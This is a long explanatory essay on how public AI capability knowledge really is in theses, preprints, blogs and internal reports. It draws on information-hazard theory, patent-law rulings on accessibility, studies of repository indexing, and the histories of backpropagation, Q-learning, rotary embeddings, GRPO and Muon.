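# How far dangerous AI capability knowledge is already public in theses, preprints and internal reports

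## What it means for AI capability knowledge to be public

AI capability knowledge is technical knowledge that helps someone build a more capable artificial intelligence (AI) system or get a hazardous ability out of one. It includes training recipes, datasets, code, ways to word a request so that a model performs better, and reports of what a system has done. The people who do this work write much of it down. Students put it in theses, researchers post it online before a journal has reviewed it, and companies keep it in internal reports, some of which become public.

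Debates about restricting such documents often centre on the claim that the knowledge is already public, so withholding it achieves nothing. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes researchers who defend risky papers on the grounds that they add little to the existing literature. But "public" covers both a thesis that three people have opened and a method that every AI engineer uses, and these differ enormously in how much they help anyone.

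In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He left aside false information, which also does harm. He did not weigh the harms of true information against the benefits of openness, so calling something an information hazard does not settle whether it should be kept secret.

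### Three kinds of capability knowledge

Most capability knowledge consists of methods that improve models in general, which a hospital and a fraudster can use equally well. Some reduce the computation needed to train a model. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Faster chips don't affect this figure, because it counts operations rather than time. Others improve a model that already exists. Kembery cites another estimate that some of these, such as prompting a model to reason in steps, bring gains equal to 5 to 20 times more training computation, at less than 1% of the cost.

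A much smaller body of knowledge concerns how to adapt a model to a hazardous task: which examples to train it on, which tools to connect, and how to tell whether it is getting better at the task. This knowledge often adds little to general methods. Kembery's example is GPT4chan, a language model that its maker trained on racist hate speech and that people downloaded nearly 1,500 times before it was removed. Its maker used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. Thousands of developers use the same technique for ordinary products, and only the choice of data made this result objectionable. So a reader who inspects documents for hazardous content will find the task-specific knowledge but miss nearly all of the general knowledge that made it effective.

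Public knowledge also includes the fact that something can be done. Bostrom gives the example of the nuclear bomb, where demonstrating that it works makes it more likely that someone else will set out to build one and succeed. An imitator who knows that the goal is reachable can justify years of spending that would otherwise look like a gamble. Bostrom distinguishes this general idea from detailed data such as a blueprint, but notes that the idea alone may be enough to guide a suitably prepared developer.

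California law now requires some AI companies to publish bare facts about their models' dangerous capabilities. Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, applies most heavily to "large frontier developers", meaning companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI law, such a company must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, and their results, by the day it deploys a new model. These summaries can show whether a model gives serious help with a dangerous task without showing how to obtain that help. The company may redact passages to protect public safety or trade secrets, among other grounds, but it must describe the nature of each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and an attentive rival can learn a little from that description.

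### Who writes the documents, and for whom

A student writes a thesis to earn a degree, and many theses have few readers beyond the supervisor and examiners. A preprint is a research paper posted before peer review. Researchers write it for other researchers, usually to share a result quickly and be the first credited with it. An internal report is written for use inside an organisation, whether or not it later gets out, and its intended readers are colleagues and managers who already know the background.

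Grey literature is librarians' term for documents issued outside journals and commercial publishers. It includes theses, technical reports, working papers, government documents, white papers and, by many definitions, blog posts. These documents have no publisher whose business is to check, catalogue and promote them.

One text can belong to several of these types. Kembery's text is a Cambridge master's dissertation from July 2024, which the author later posted as a preprint with light edits. The argument is nearly the same, but the preprint probably has different readers.

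Internal reports need more care, because some of their readers are outside the organisation. California's act, for example, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, by default every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in its analysis *SB 53* (2025), lists their removal among the changes legislators made to address opposition.

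Patent law makes a similar distinction between circulation and publication. According to *“Printed Publications” as Prior Art* (2024), a chapter of the US Patent and Trademark Office's manual for examiners, a document kept inside an organisation under a confidentiality policy is not a publication, however many copies exist. In one case, about fifty organisations had received reports on a military computer system, and the library that held the reports admitted only people on the project. The court ruled that the reports were not publications because the public did not have enough access to them.

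### Nominally public and effectively public

A document is nominally public if anyone who knows where to look can lawfully access it. Knowledge is effectively public if people who want it are likely to find it, understand it and use it with the time and money they are willing to spend. The definition includes time and money because equally open documents may describe a method that takes an afternoon to apply and one that takes a specialist two years.

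Courts have had to decide when a document counts as public, because an inventor cannot patent what the public already possesses. Their test is whether people with ordinary skill in the field, "exercising reasonable diligence", can locate the document. Some documents that look open fail this test. In a 1989 case, *In re Cronyn*, student theses were on the shelves of a chemistry library, but the only index to them was a shoe box of cards sorted alphabetically by student name. Someone who was interested in the subject but didn't know a student's name had no sensible way to find them, and the court held that the theses were not accessible to the public. A 2018 decision, *Acceleration Bay v. Activision Blizzard*, reached the same conclusion about a technical report on a university website, which listed reports only by author or year and had an unreliable keyword search.

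USPTO adds that once a document is accessible, nobody need prove that anyone actually looked at it. That rule makes sense for deciding who owns an invention. It is of much less use for judging danger, since an accessible document that nobody has read has not yet helped anyone do anything. Between the writing of a document and a working system there are five steps:

1. The document exists.
2. Someone finds it.
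3. That person recognises that it is useful.
4. They understand it.
5. They make it work.

Discoverability, the likelihood that a competent searcher finds a document with a given amount of effort, concerns only the second of these. Recognizing what a document could be used for is a separate hurdle, because authors rarely mention every use of their work. A thesis on training small models cheaply may have a title about efficiency and never mention the misuse it makes affordable. Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for the risk created by drawing attention to a potent idea, even one that is already public. Someone who means harm has a vast number of possible methods to search through, and anyone who points to a potent one shortens that search. A document can therefore go from nominally to effectively public overnight because a well-known person linked to it.

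Shevlane and Dafoe use "absorption and application capacity" to mean the ability to understand a document and make it work. They ask whether potential attackers would read and understand the research, and whether they would also need money and further expertise to use it. Part of what a document leaves out may be tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people gain by practice. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, describe it as "embodied in people rather than words, equations, or diagrams" and judge it crucial to the design of nuclear weapons.

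The difficulty of these last steps also depends on what researchers release. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a scientific insight most helps skilled groups who could not quite have reached it alone. Code is more helpful to less skilled users, since experts could rebuild it from the paper. A model's trained parameters, or weights, most help groups with little money, because they don't have to pay for training. In each case, the people who gain most can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

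The mere fact that something can be done does not fit this scheme well. Anyone can learn it from a headline, so finding and understanding it take almost no effort, but making it work may require reinventing the method.

The distinction has legal consequences too. California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that a model produces if it is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from some source other than a foundation model, the act's term for a general-purpose AI model of any size that its developer trained on a broad set of data. The act's list of definitions does not specify how accessible the information must be. One thesis in a shoe box could take a model's answer outside the definition if nominal publicity suffices, but not if the words mean something nearer to effective publicity. The phrase "substantially similar form" may also matter,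 because a model that finds a forgotten thesis, explains it and adapts it to the user's equipment has supplied much that the thesis did not. Effective publicity seems the better reading for a law about risk, though the patent cases suggest that courts would have to settle the question document by document.

### An invented example

The thesis and numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a thesis contains a useful method and that 1,000 people are capable of using it. In a year, 5% of them (50 people) find the thesis, 20% of those (10) see the method's use, and 10% of those (one) both understand the method and make it work. Now suppose that better search raises the first rate to 50%, while the thesis and the other rates stay the same. Then 500 people find the thesis, 100 see the method's use, and ten succeed.

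Because the rates multiply, a tenfold rise in any one of them would have the same effect, but not all of them can rise that far. The share who find the thesis could grow twentyfold before reaching 100%, the share who succeed tenfold, and the share who see its use only fivefold. Obscurity is therefore the largest single protection in this example, and it is the one that a better search tool can remove without anyone becoming more skilled.

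The example assumes that the later rates stay fixed, but better search could plausibly lower or raise them. People who find an obscure thesis under poor search are probably specialists looking for something like it, while the extra 450 whom better search brings in may be more casual readers. If only 10% of these newcomers see the use of the thesis and 5% of those succeed, they add about two successes instead of nine. But a tool that finds the thesis may also explain it and help with the code. If it doubles both later rates, the ten successes become forty.

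| Invented case | Find it | See its use | Succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search, one year | 50 | 10 | 1 |
| Better search, later rates fixed | 500 | 100 | 10 |
| Better search, less able newcomers | 500 | 55 | about 3 |
| Better search that also doubles the later rates | 500 | 200 | 40 |
| Poor search, ten years | about 401 | about 80 | about 8 |

The last row drops the one-year limit. If each person who has not yet found the thesis has a 5% chance of finding it every year, about 40% will have found it after ten years, so waiting raises the share nearly as much as better search does. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for most documents, because methods go out of date and someone who never looks in the right place does not get a new chance each year.

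The other large assumption is that the 1,000 people act independently. If they do, and each has a 0.1% chance of success, the expected number of successes is one, but there is still about a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that nobody succeeds. With better search, each person's chance is 1%, and the chance that nobody succeeds falls to about 1 in 23,000. If a single success is enough to do the harm, this fall matters more than the rise in expected successes from one to ten.

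Real people do not act independently. They may all fail for the same reason, such as the thesis omitting a setting the method needs to run. One person's success can also help the rest. If someone gets the method working and posts the code, the other 999 no longer need to find the thesis, see its use or understand it. Diffusion, the spread of methods, code, data or models from one group to others, can therefore turn one success into hundreds, and a count that treats each reader separately does not include this effect.

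The example also does not measure harm. Most capable people do not want to misuse what they read, and some of those who succeed would have obtained the method without the thesis, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession.

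## How theses are stored, found and overlooked

In the invented example, obscurity gave the most protection because only 5% of capable people found the thesis in a year. How hard a real thesis is to find depends on how the university library, search engines and other researchers handle it.

Today a student usually uploads the thesis to the university's repository, an online archive of its own work. The library may withhold the text for a time under an embargo, for instance while the student turns chapters into articles. Someone fills in a catalogue record with the title, author, date and perhaps the subject. A search engine's crawler, a program that collects web pages for an index, later visits the repository, and searchers may then find the thesis in the results and open it. If any of these steps fails, most readers never reach the thesis.

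### Deposit and cataloguing

Patent courts have examined the early steps in unusual detail. Under the US law then in force, an inventor lost the right to a patent if a publication had described the invention more than a year before the application. The judges therefore applied the reasonable-diligence test as of the day one year before the application, known as the critical date. In *In re Hall* (1986), the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patents, added that a skilled reader must also be able to make the invention from the document without further research.

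The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals held in *In re Bayer* (1978) that a master's thesis was not yet public while it waited to be catalogued. The University of Toledo's library received the chemistry student's thesis by 1 May 1966, kept it in an office open only to library employees, and finished processing it on 7 March 1967, eight days after the critical date. The patent office argued that the thesis was already public because the three academics who had examined it could have asked for it and told others where it was. The judges rejected this argument and put the probability of public knowledge at "virtually nil", because none of the library's ordinary research aids led to the thesis. They also took the library's slowness into account, because it delayed public access.

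In *Hall* the thesis was a doctoral dissertation that Freiburg University's library had received on 4 November 1977. The librarian couldn't say exactly when it became available, but estimated early December from the library's usual practice, well before the critical date in February. The inventor objected that one catalogued thesis in one university library was not enough to inform the interested public. The court rejected this, and its opinion does not treat the dissertation's German title as an obstacle. The cataloguing was decisive, because once the library had indexed and shelved the thesis, an American inventor could no longer patent what it described.

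*In re Marshall W. Cronyn* (1989), the shoe box case, was decided the other way because the theses were indexed only by student name. The three theses had plain, descriptive titles, so anyone who read all 450 cards in the box would probably have noticed them. At five seconds a card, that takes less than forty minutes. The harder part was knowing to look in this college's box. Judge Mayer dissented, arguing that a thesis on an open library shelf is published and that the quality of the index is only one factor. His view is close to nominal publicity. The majority required only slightly more, since Freiburg's catalogue was enough in *Hall*.

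Catalogue records can also be wrong. In *Application of William L. Tenney, Paul A. Frank and Scoville E. Knox* (1958), the patent office's board conceded that a faulty entry in a government bibliography would tend to mislead the public about what was on a reel of microfilm. Faults in online catalogues are harder to see, because a broken search form looks the same as a working one. Herndon (2018), in *What is a Printed Publication for Prior Art Purposes?*, describes the *Acceleration Bay* case, in which the administrator of a university's website testified that he didn't know how its search worked and had never used the advanced search to look for the technical report at issue. A later search for words from the report's title and abstract found nothing. Herndon contrasts this with *In re Lister*, in which a manuscript counted as public from the day it entered databases where people could search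 titles by keyword.

### What search engines index

Most people look for theses with a general search engine or Google Scholar, Google's search engine for academic writing, rather than checking hundreds of university catalogues one at a time. A thesis that those search engines miss is hard to find, even if its own library has catalogued it correctly.

Arlitsch and O'Brien (2012), in *Invisible institutional repositories*, surveyed repositories across the United States to see how much of their content Google Scholar had indexed. According to SciELO, an open-access publishing network, they analysed 21 university repositories and found that the search engines indexed only about 30% of the documents. In a talk on the same work, Arlitsch and O'Brien blamed the format of the catalogue records. Most repositories used Dublin Core, a general scheme for describing documents, which cannot adequately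 record the bibliographic details of an academic paper. In its guidelines, Google Scholar told repositories to use Dublin Core "only as a last resort".

Arlitsch and O'Brien tested this explanation at the University of Utah by converting the records of a subset of papers into formats that Google Scholar recommended. They made three attempts, and in the last two the share of papers indexed eventually rose above 90%. The papers themselves hadn't changed, which is good evidence that their records had been keeping them out of the index.

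Brody (2012), a developer of the repository software EPrints, offered a different explanation for the low figures. Google indexes a bare catalogue record, but Google Scholar looks for the full text. A repository with many records and few open files will therefore do badly in Google Scholar, however well it describes them. The Utah result suggests that missing files can't be the only cause, but they may explain much of the difference between repositories. Someone looking for a method can read a thesis with a badly formatted record once they find it, but if the record has no file, they learn only that the thesis exists and have to write to the library.

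Later estimates are much higher for some repositories. Kousha and Thelwall (2019), in *Can Google Scholar and Mendeley help to assess the scholarly impacts of dissertations?*, estimated that by November 2018 Google Scholar had indexed 90% of the theses in the University of Glasgow's repository (6,650 of 7,372) and 96% of those at the London School of Economics (3,560 of 3,691). They chose these two as examples of well-covered collections, so the figures don't show that the average repository improved from 30% to over 90% in six years.

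The same researchers found that Google Scholar had indexed nothing directly from DART-Europe, a portal that claimed to list 805,570 open theses from 617 universities. Google Scholar can probably still find some of these theses, because universities also keep many of them in their own repositories. The number of theses a search engine has indexed directly from one website is therefore only a lower limit on how many of that site's theses it can find.

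Someone who finds a thesis may still be unable to read all of it. ProQuest, a commercial database of mostly North American dissertations, usually lets people whose library doesn't subscribe read the first 24 pages free. In many theses, those pages cover the introduction but end well before the method. ProQuest announced in 2017 that Google Scholar would index half a million of its dissertations, but a year later Kousha and Thelwall counted about 250,000. Other theses don't appear in search results at all because they exist only on paper, are under embargo, or are on websites that crawlers can't search.

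### How often researchers cite theses

Citations give a rough idea of how much theses are used once they are available. Larivière, Zuccala and Archambault (2007), in *The Declining Scientific Impact of Theses*, searched the reference lists of journal papers published between 1900 and 2004. From 1980 onwards, theses made up 0.67% of the 329 million references in over 12 million natural science and engineering papers. In the social sciences and humanities the figure was 0.93%. Across all fields, papers averaged 0.21 references to theses in 1980 and 0.16 in 2004.

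The decline accelerated after 2001, just when universities were putting theses online in large numbers. If poor access had been the main reason researchers ignored theses, citations should have risen. Larivière and colleagues suggest instead that researchers may prefer to cite the articles and books that come out of a thesis, and that more students may be submitting a set of published papers instead of one long text. They also found that over a quarter of citations to theses in the natural sciences and engineering were self-citations, compared with 10% of references generally.

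Kousha and Thelwall describe a 2018 study by Rasuli, Schöpfel and Prost, which found that the share of publications citing at least one dissertation had risen since 1996, though it was still only about 1.5% overall. This rise and the decline shown by other counts could both be real. Reference lists have become longer, so more papers can cite a thesis even while theses shrink as a share of all references.

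Kousha and Thelwall also checked 77,884 American doctoral dissertations from 2013 to 2017 and found that 20% had at least one citation in Google Scholar by November 2018. Some were barely a year old, so the eventual share will be higher. But the sample contains only dissertations that Google Scholar had indexed. The researchers' search found 30% of the dissertations that ProQuest listed for those years, and they couldn't tell how much of the gap was due to Google Scholar's coverage and how much to their own search method. The sample therefore leaves out the theses that are hardest to find, which are presumably cited less often.

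Whether a dissertation is cited depends heavily on its field. In a later study, *Google Books, Scopus, Microsoft Academic and Mendeley for impact assessment of doctoral dissertations*, Kousha and Thelwall (2020) searched two large citation databases and found citations to 24% of engineering dissertations but only 6% of those in the medical sciences. AI research is closer to engineering, where researchers apparently make some use of theses.

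An uncited thesis may still have readers. One study that Kousha and Thelwall review found that engineering dissertations had on average 215 times as many views as citations. Someone who wants to use a method without writing a paper about it has no reason to cite anything. Readers may also find a thesis's contents in another publication. A 2013 dissertation on the fisher, a forest carnivore, had seven citations, while an article with the same title as its third chapter had 97, so the dissertation's citation count alone would have made the work seem little known.

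### Backpropagation before neural networks

AI has some well-known cases of neglected theses, and the best known concerns backpropagation, the method used to train nearly all modern AI systems. A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units, and numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training the network requires knowing how its error would change if each weight changed slightly. Testing this by changing one weight at a time and rerunning the network would take a million extra runs for a million weights. Backpropagation gets all million answers with roughly the computation of a few runs. It works backwards from the error through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to multiply the effects of successive steps and reusing the results that many weights share.

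Seppo Linnainmaa set out the efficient form of this calculation, with computer code, in his 1970 master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, which was about how rounding errors build up in long computations. In *backstory of backpropagation*, Liu writes that Linnainmaa has "priority but no paternity", noting that the thesis was in Finnish and that Linnainmaa never published it. Linnainmaa published a paper in English in 1976, but Liu thinks it could have mattered only to research on automatic differentiation (computing derivatives of programs by machine), not to research on neural networks.

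Paul Werbos came much closer to the method's eventual use in neural networks. His 1974 Harvard doctoral thesis was in English, and one subsection contained a preliminary discussion of them, according to the timeline in *Who invented backpropagation?* by Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has long argued that the field credits the wrong people. Liu writes that Werbos had developed the algorithm by 1971 but was frustrated in his attempts to publish it until about 1982. Schmidhuber maintains in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"* that the 1974 thesis did not have Linnainmaa's efficient form of the method. If he is right, a reader who had found the thesis in 1974 would still have had to invent that form.

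Other researchers later arrived at backpropagation themselves. Liu dates David Rumelhart's reinvention of the method to 1982, and Schmidhuber lists related publications by Parker and by LeCun in 1985. In 1986, sixteen years after Linnainmaa's thesis and twelve after Werbos's, Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper in *Nature* that made backpropagation popular. Cai and Yuan report in *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) that Hinton says he did not invent it.

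The difficulty of finding the theses probably caused less of that delay than the story suggests. Cai and Yuan note that in the early 1960s several researchers had derived the basics in control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes. Schmidhuber cites a derivation that Stuart Dreyfus published in 1962 using only the chain rule. Neural network researchers could have found much of what they needed in published papers, without reading a thesis in Finnish or travelling to Helsinki, but they mostly didn't. They worked in a different field and had no reason to think that control theorists had solved their problem.

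The method was also less useful in 1970. Schmidhuber remarks that the 1986 results came from computers 10,000 times faster per dollar than those of the 1960s. A researcher who read Linnainmaa's thesis when it was submitted could have trained only very small networks. Part of the sixteen-year delay was therefore due to hardware, and a better library catalogue would not have shortened that part.

### A German diploma thesis and a quick success

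Sepp Hochreiter's 1991 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich explained why backpropagation often failed in networks with many layers and in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. As the error signal travels back through the network, each layer multiplies it by a weight and by the slope of the unit's response curve. The slope of the S-shaped logistic curve, which was then common, is never more than 0.25. If the weights are no larger than one, ten layers multiply the signal by at most 0.25 to the power of ten, or about one millionth, so the early layers receive almost no information about how to improve.

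This is the vanishing gradient problem. Large weights can cause the opposite problem. With a weight of 8 and the steepest slope, each layer doubles the signal, so ten layers multiply it by 1,024.

Hochreiter wrote in German, and his was a diploma thesis, roughly the equivalent of a master's thesis, which libraries treat as a minor category. The German National Library's *Dissertations and postdoctoral theses* explains that German universities must in principle publish all doctoral and postdoctoral theses, and that the library's collection of them goes back to 1913, but a diploma thesis is neither. The obscurity lasted only about three years, until Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi published an English analysis of much the same difficulty in 1994. Hochreiter also kept working on it, and in 1997 he and Schmidhuber, his thesis supervisor, published long short-term memory, a network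 design that largely avoids the problem and that engineers later used widely.

Researchers can take up a thesis almost at once, as they did with Christopher Watkins's 1989 doctoral thesis at Cambridge. It introduced Q-learning, a way for a program to learn from rewards by trial and error. The program keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each situation. After acting, it moves that estimate part of the way towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action now open to it.

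By 1990 Richard Sutton, a leading researcher on this kind of learning, had built Q-learning into a system of his own. In 1992 Watkins and Peter Dayan published a journal article proving that Q-learning's estimates converge on the right values under certain conditions. Watkins had several advantages over the other authors. He wrote in English, about a problem that a small group of researchers already considered their own. He knew some of them, having written a technical report with Sutton and Andrew Barto in 1989, so they did not need a search engine to find his thesis.

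| Thesis | Language | How the idea reached its users | Years after the thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linnainmaa, 1970 | Finnish | Others popularised the method in neural networks, 1986 | 16 |
| Werbos, 1974 | English | The same 1986 paper, though his own work had begun to spread by about 1982 | 12 (about 8) |
| Hochreiter, 1991 | German | Others published a similar analysis in English, 1994 | 3 |
| Watkins, 1989 | English | Another researcher used the thesis's method, 1990 | 1 |

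### Whether obscurity protects

Obscurity hides a thesis only from people who don't already know its author. Linnainmaa's powerful method did sit in a library for over a decade without having any effect. But Werbos spent about ten years trying to tell people what he had found, and Hochreiter and Watkins both kept working on their subjects after graduating. A student's supervisor, examiners and colleagues also know what is in the thesis. The patent office made a similar point in *Bayer* and lost, reasonably enough, because the question there was what the public possessed. If the method were dangerous, three knowledgeable people who are free to talk would matter much more than they did in that case.

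Also, no one was searching university libraries for backpropagation, so the long delay shows that researchers didn't come across the method while doing other things. It is weak evidence about whether someone looking for something specific would find it, and weaker still if the searcher is an AI agent that can read Finnish.

These cases can also be read as showing that obscurity only delays the spread of a method, because someone else will have the same idea. The run of publications on backpropagation in the 1980s supports this, as does the 1994 paper on vanishing gradients. The length of the delay seems to depend on how many people are working on the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each research group has a 10% chance of rediscovering a method in any given year. One group would take ten years on average. If ten groups work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds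 in a given year is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, and the average wait falls to about a year and a half. Far more people work on AI now than in 1970, so a generally useful method in an overlooked thesis would probably be rediscovered in much less than sixteen years.

Famous cases are a biased sample from which to draw this conclusion, however. Historians know about Linnainmaa's thesis because other people rediscovered its contents and made them important, and Schmidhuber and others then looked for who had been first. A valuable method in a 1970 thesis that nobody has thought of since cannot appear in any such history. The cases therefore show that rediscovery happens, but they can't show how often it fails to happen.

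All four theses also concern general methods, which many researchers had good reasons to want. Fewer people are looking for ways to adapt a model to one particular hazardous task, so an obscure account of how to do it might stay unused for much longer. It would also be harder to tell when its obscurity no longer gave any protection. Rumelhart and his colleagues published in *Nature*, but a group that rediscovered a harmful technique in order to use it would have strong reason to keep quiet.

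## How preprints and informal posts spread AI methods

Linnainmaa's thesis sat in a Helsinki library for sixteen years before other researchers made its method popular. Blog posts, forum threads and preprints can spread a method much faster. Four methods that language-model developers now use widely each appeared in a named model from another organisation within about seven months of the method's first public account, although one began on a personal blog in Chinese and another on Reddit.

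### A blog post in Chinese

Rotary position embedding gives a language model information about word order. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that process text by comparing each token (a word or piece of a word) with other tokens. The comparison alone ignores order, so it treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" alike. Designers usually dealt with this by adding position-dependent numbers to each token.

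In March 2021 Su Jianlin, a researcher at a software company in Shenzhen, proposed a different solution on his blog, *Scientific Spaces*. The model represents a token as a long list of numbers. Su grouped these into pairs, treated each pair as an arrow on a flat sheet, and turned the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. At 10 degrees per position, for example, tokens at positions 3 and 5 turn by 30 and 50 degrees, and tokens at positions 103 and 105 turn by 1,030 and 1,050 degrees. The difference is 20 degrees in both cases. Since the model compares tokens by how well their arrows line up, the rotation affects the result only through the distance between the tokens.

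Su and colleagues described rotary position embedding in an English preprint, *RoFormer*, in April 2021. That month EleutherAI, a volunteer research group formed on the chat service Discord, published its own explanation in English with code and test results. Its members noted that the method had already attracted wide interest among Chinese researchers working on language processing. By June, people in the group had used it in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. Google used it in PaLM in 2022, and Meta used it in LLaMA in 2023.

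A competent programmer could have implemented the method from Su's formulas alone, because it changes only a few lines of a transformer's code. But a reader in March 2021 had little reason to believe that it would help a large English model. EleutherAI's tests provided evidence that it would, and its members could run them on small models first, with little compute.

### A longer memory, posted on Reddit

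LLaMA's developers trained it on passages of up to 2,048 tokens, and its output became incoherent on anything much longer. This was partly because the model encodes each token's position by rotating vectors, and its training had not included the angles for a position such as 5,000.

In June 2023 a hobbyist writing as kaiokendev described a simple remedy, which was to scale down the position numbers. Dividing every position by four, for example, fits a text of 8,192 tokens into the range the model was trained on. Within days, Shouyuan Chen, Sherman Wong and colleagues at Meta published the same idea in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation* (2023), and acknowledged the hobbyist's post as concurrent work.

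Some of a token's arrows turn quickly and distinguish neighbouring words, while others turn so slowly that a full circle takes about 54,000 positions. Squeezing the text by dividing every position by four slows all the arrows, including the quick ones, which makes neighbouring words harder to tell apart. At the end of June a Reddit user called bloc97 proposed changing one constant in the formula for the angles, so that the quickest arrow keeps its speed, the slowest turns at a quarter of its old speed, and the rest fall in between. For LLaMA's dimensions the constant rises from 10,000 to about 40,900. The method took three lines in the poster's demonstration code and worked without further training, though with some loss of quality. Another user soon posted a version that adjusts the constant as the text grows.

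Bowen Peng, Jeffrey Quesnelle and colleagues described these methods two months later in *YaRN* (2023), along with an improved method, also called YaRN. The paper reports that Alibaba's Qwen-7B, released at the start of August, used the second Reddit method about five weeks after it was posted. It also lists Meta's Code Llama, from late August, as using the first, although Meta had its own people working on the same problem and may not have needed Reddit. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used the YaRN method in DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024.

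This method was the easiest of the four for readers to try. They already had LLaMA's weights, so they could paste in three lines of code and see within minutes whether the model still wrote coherent text at 8,000 tokens. The post would have been nearly useless to someone without a model to modify.

### GRPO, in a preprint about mathematics

*DeepSeekMath*, a February 2024 preprint by Zhihong Shao, Peiyi Wang and colleagues, mostly at DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a way to train a model by trial and error. The preprint's title and opening pages are about a seven-billion-parameter model for mathematics.

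The model answers a question, a program or another model scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The raw score is a poor training signal on its own, because a perfect score means little on a question the model always gets right. The usual method, proximal policy optimisation, therefore trains a second network to predict the model's score and rewards answers that score above the prediction. The second network is often about as large as the first, so it uses a lot of memory and computation.

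Shao and colleagues dropped it. They had the model answer the same question many times, 64 in their experiments, and compared the answers with one another. An answer's score is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary:

score = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives scores of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training then makes the two correct answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. If only one answer is correct, it scores about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58, so a rare success counts for more. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question provides no training signal.

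In a February 2024 preprint, DeepSeek reported that the training method GRPO had raised its model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. DeepSeek used GRPO again in DeepSeek-V2 three months later, and Alibaba's team reported using it for Qwen2.5-Math in September. Most of the field paid attention only in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, its answer to OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and named GRPO as the training method. By then the preprint had been public for eleven months.

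The formula is short, but reproducing DeepSeek's results took more than copying it. Qiying Yu, Zheng Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University report in *DAPO* (2025) that a plain version of GRPO brought their model to 30 points on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics contest, when DeepSeek had reported 47 for the same starting model. They reached 50 after several changes, including skipping questions where every answer earned the same reward. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Zichen Liu, Changyu Chen and colleagues argue that the formula itself is flawed, because dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. They leave the division out.

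Even the arithmetic is ambiguous, because there are two versions of the standard deviation, and a common programming library defaults to the one not used above. With that version, the four scores have a magnitude of about 0.87 instead of 1. The difference is harmless here, but a reader working only from the text has to make dozens of such choices, some of which matter.

### Muon, on a blog

An optimiser is the rule that turns the error signal from backpropagation into changes in a network's weights. For years most developers of language models used AdamW. In December 2024 Keller Jordan and colleagues described a replacement in a blog post, *Muon*. The code had been public since October, when Jordan used it in an online contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible.

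Most of a network's weights sit in large tables, or matrices, and a training step changes a whole matrix at once. Jordan and colleagues observed that these changes tend to be large in a few directions and tiny in many others. Muon evens them out, so a proposed change with strength 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another ends up with a strength of about 1 in both. Doing this exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates it with five rounds of matrix multiplication, which graphics chips do quickly.

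The contest gave outsiders a reason to believe that Muon beat AdamW. Researchers had made the same claim for many earlier optimisers, often after comparing them with a badly tuned AdamW. In the contest, anyone who tuned AdamW better would have taken the record. Muon improved the record by a factor of 1.35. The post left open whether Muon would work for models with more than 20 billion parameters.

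Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, took up that question. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (February 2025), Jingyuan Liu, Jianlin Su (who wrote the rotary embedding post) and colleagues reported that Muon needed about half the computation of AdamW for the same result. They also released Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model trained with Muon. The team had to add to the published recipe a steady pull of the weights towards zero and a correction that keeps the size of weight changes consistent between matrices of different shapes. When Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model released in July 2025, some of the internal comparison scores grew out of control, and the engineers added a further step to cap them. The blog post was enough for training a small model, but adapting the method to a large one took a well-funded team several months.

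| Method | First public account | Early model from another group | Delay | Was the text enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary position embedding | Blog, March 2021 | GPT-J, June 2021 | Under 3 months | Yes, after cheap tests |
| Context extension | Reddit, June 2023 | Qwen-7B, August 2023 | About 5 weeks | Yes, with a model to hand |
| GRPO | Preprint, February 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math, September 2024 | 7 months | For the method, but not for R1's results |
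| Muon | Blog, December 2024 (code in October) | Moonlight, February 2025 | Under 3 months | At small scale only |

These documents were only partly obscure. Su already had many readers in China, people who ran LLaMA at home gathered on r/LocalLLaMA, and rivals had begun to watch DeepSeek. It was mainly English-speaking researchers at large laboratories who overlooked the documents, and they overlooked a general method for months at most.

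### Recurrent depth and GPT-6 Astra

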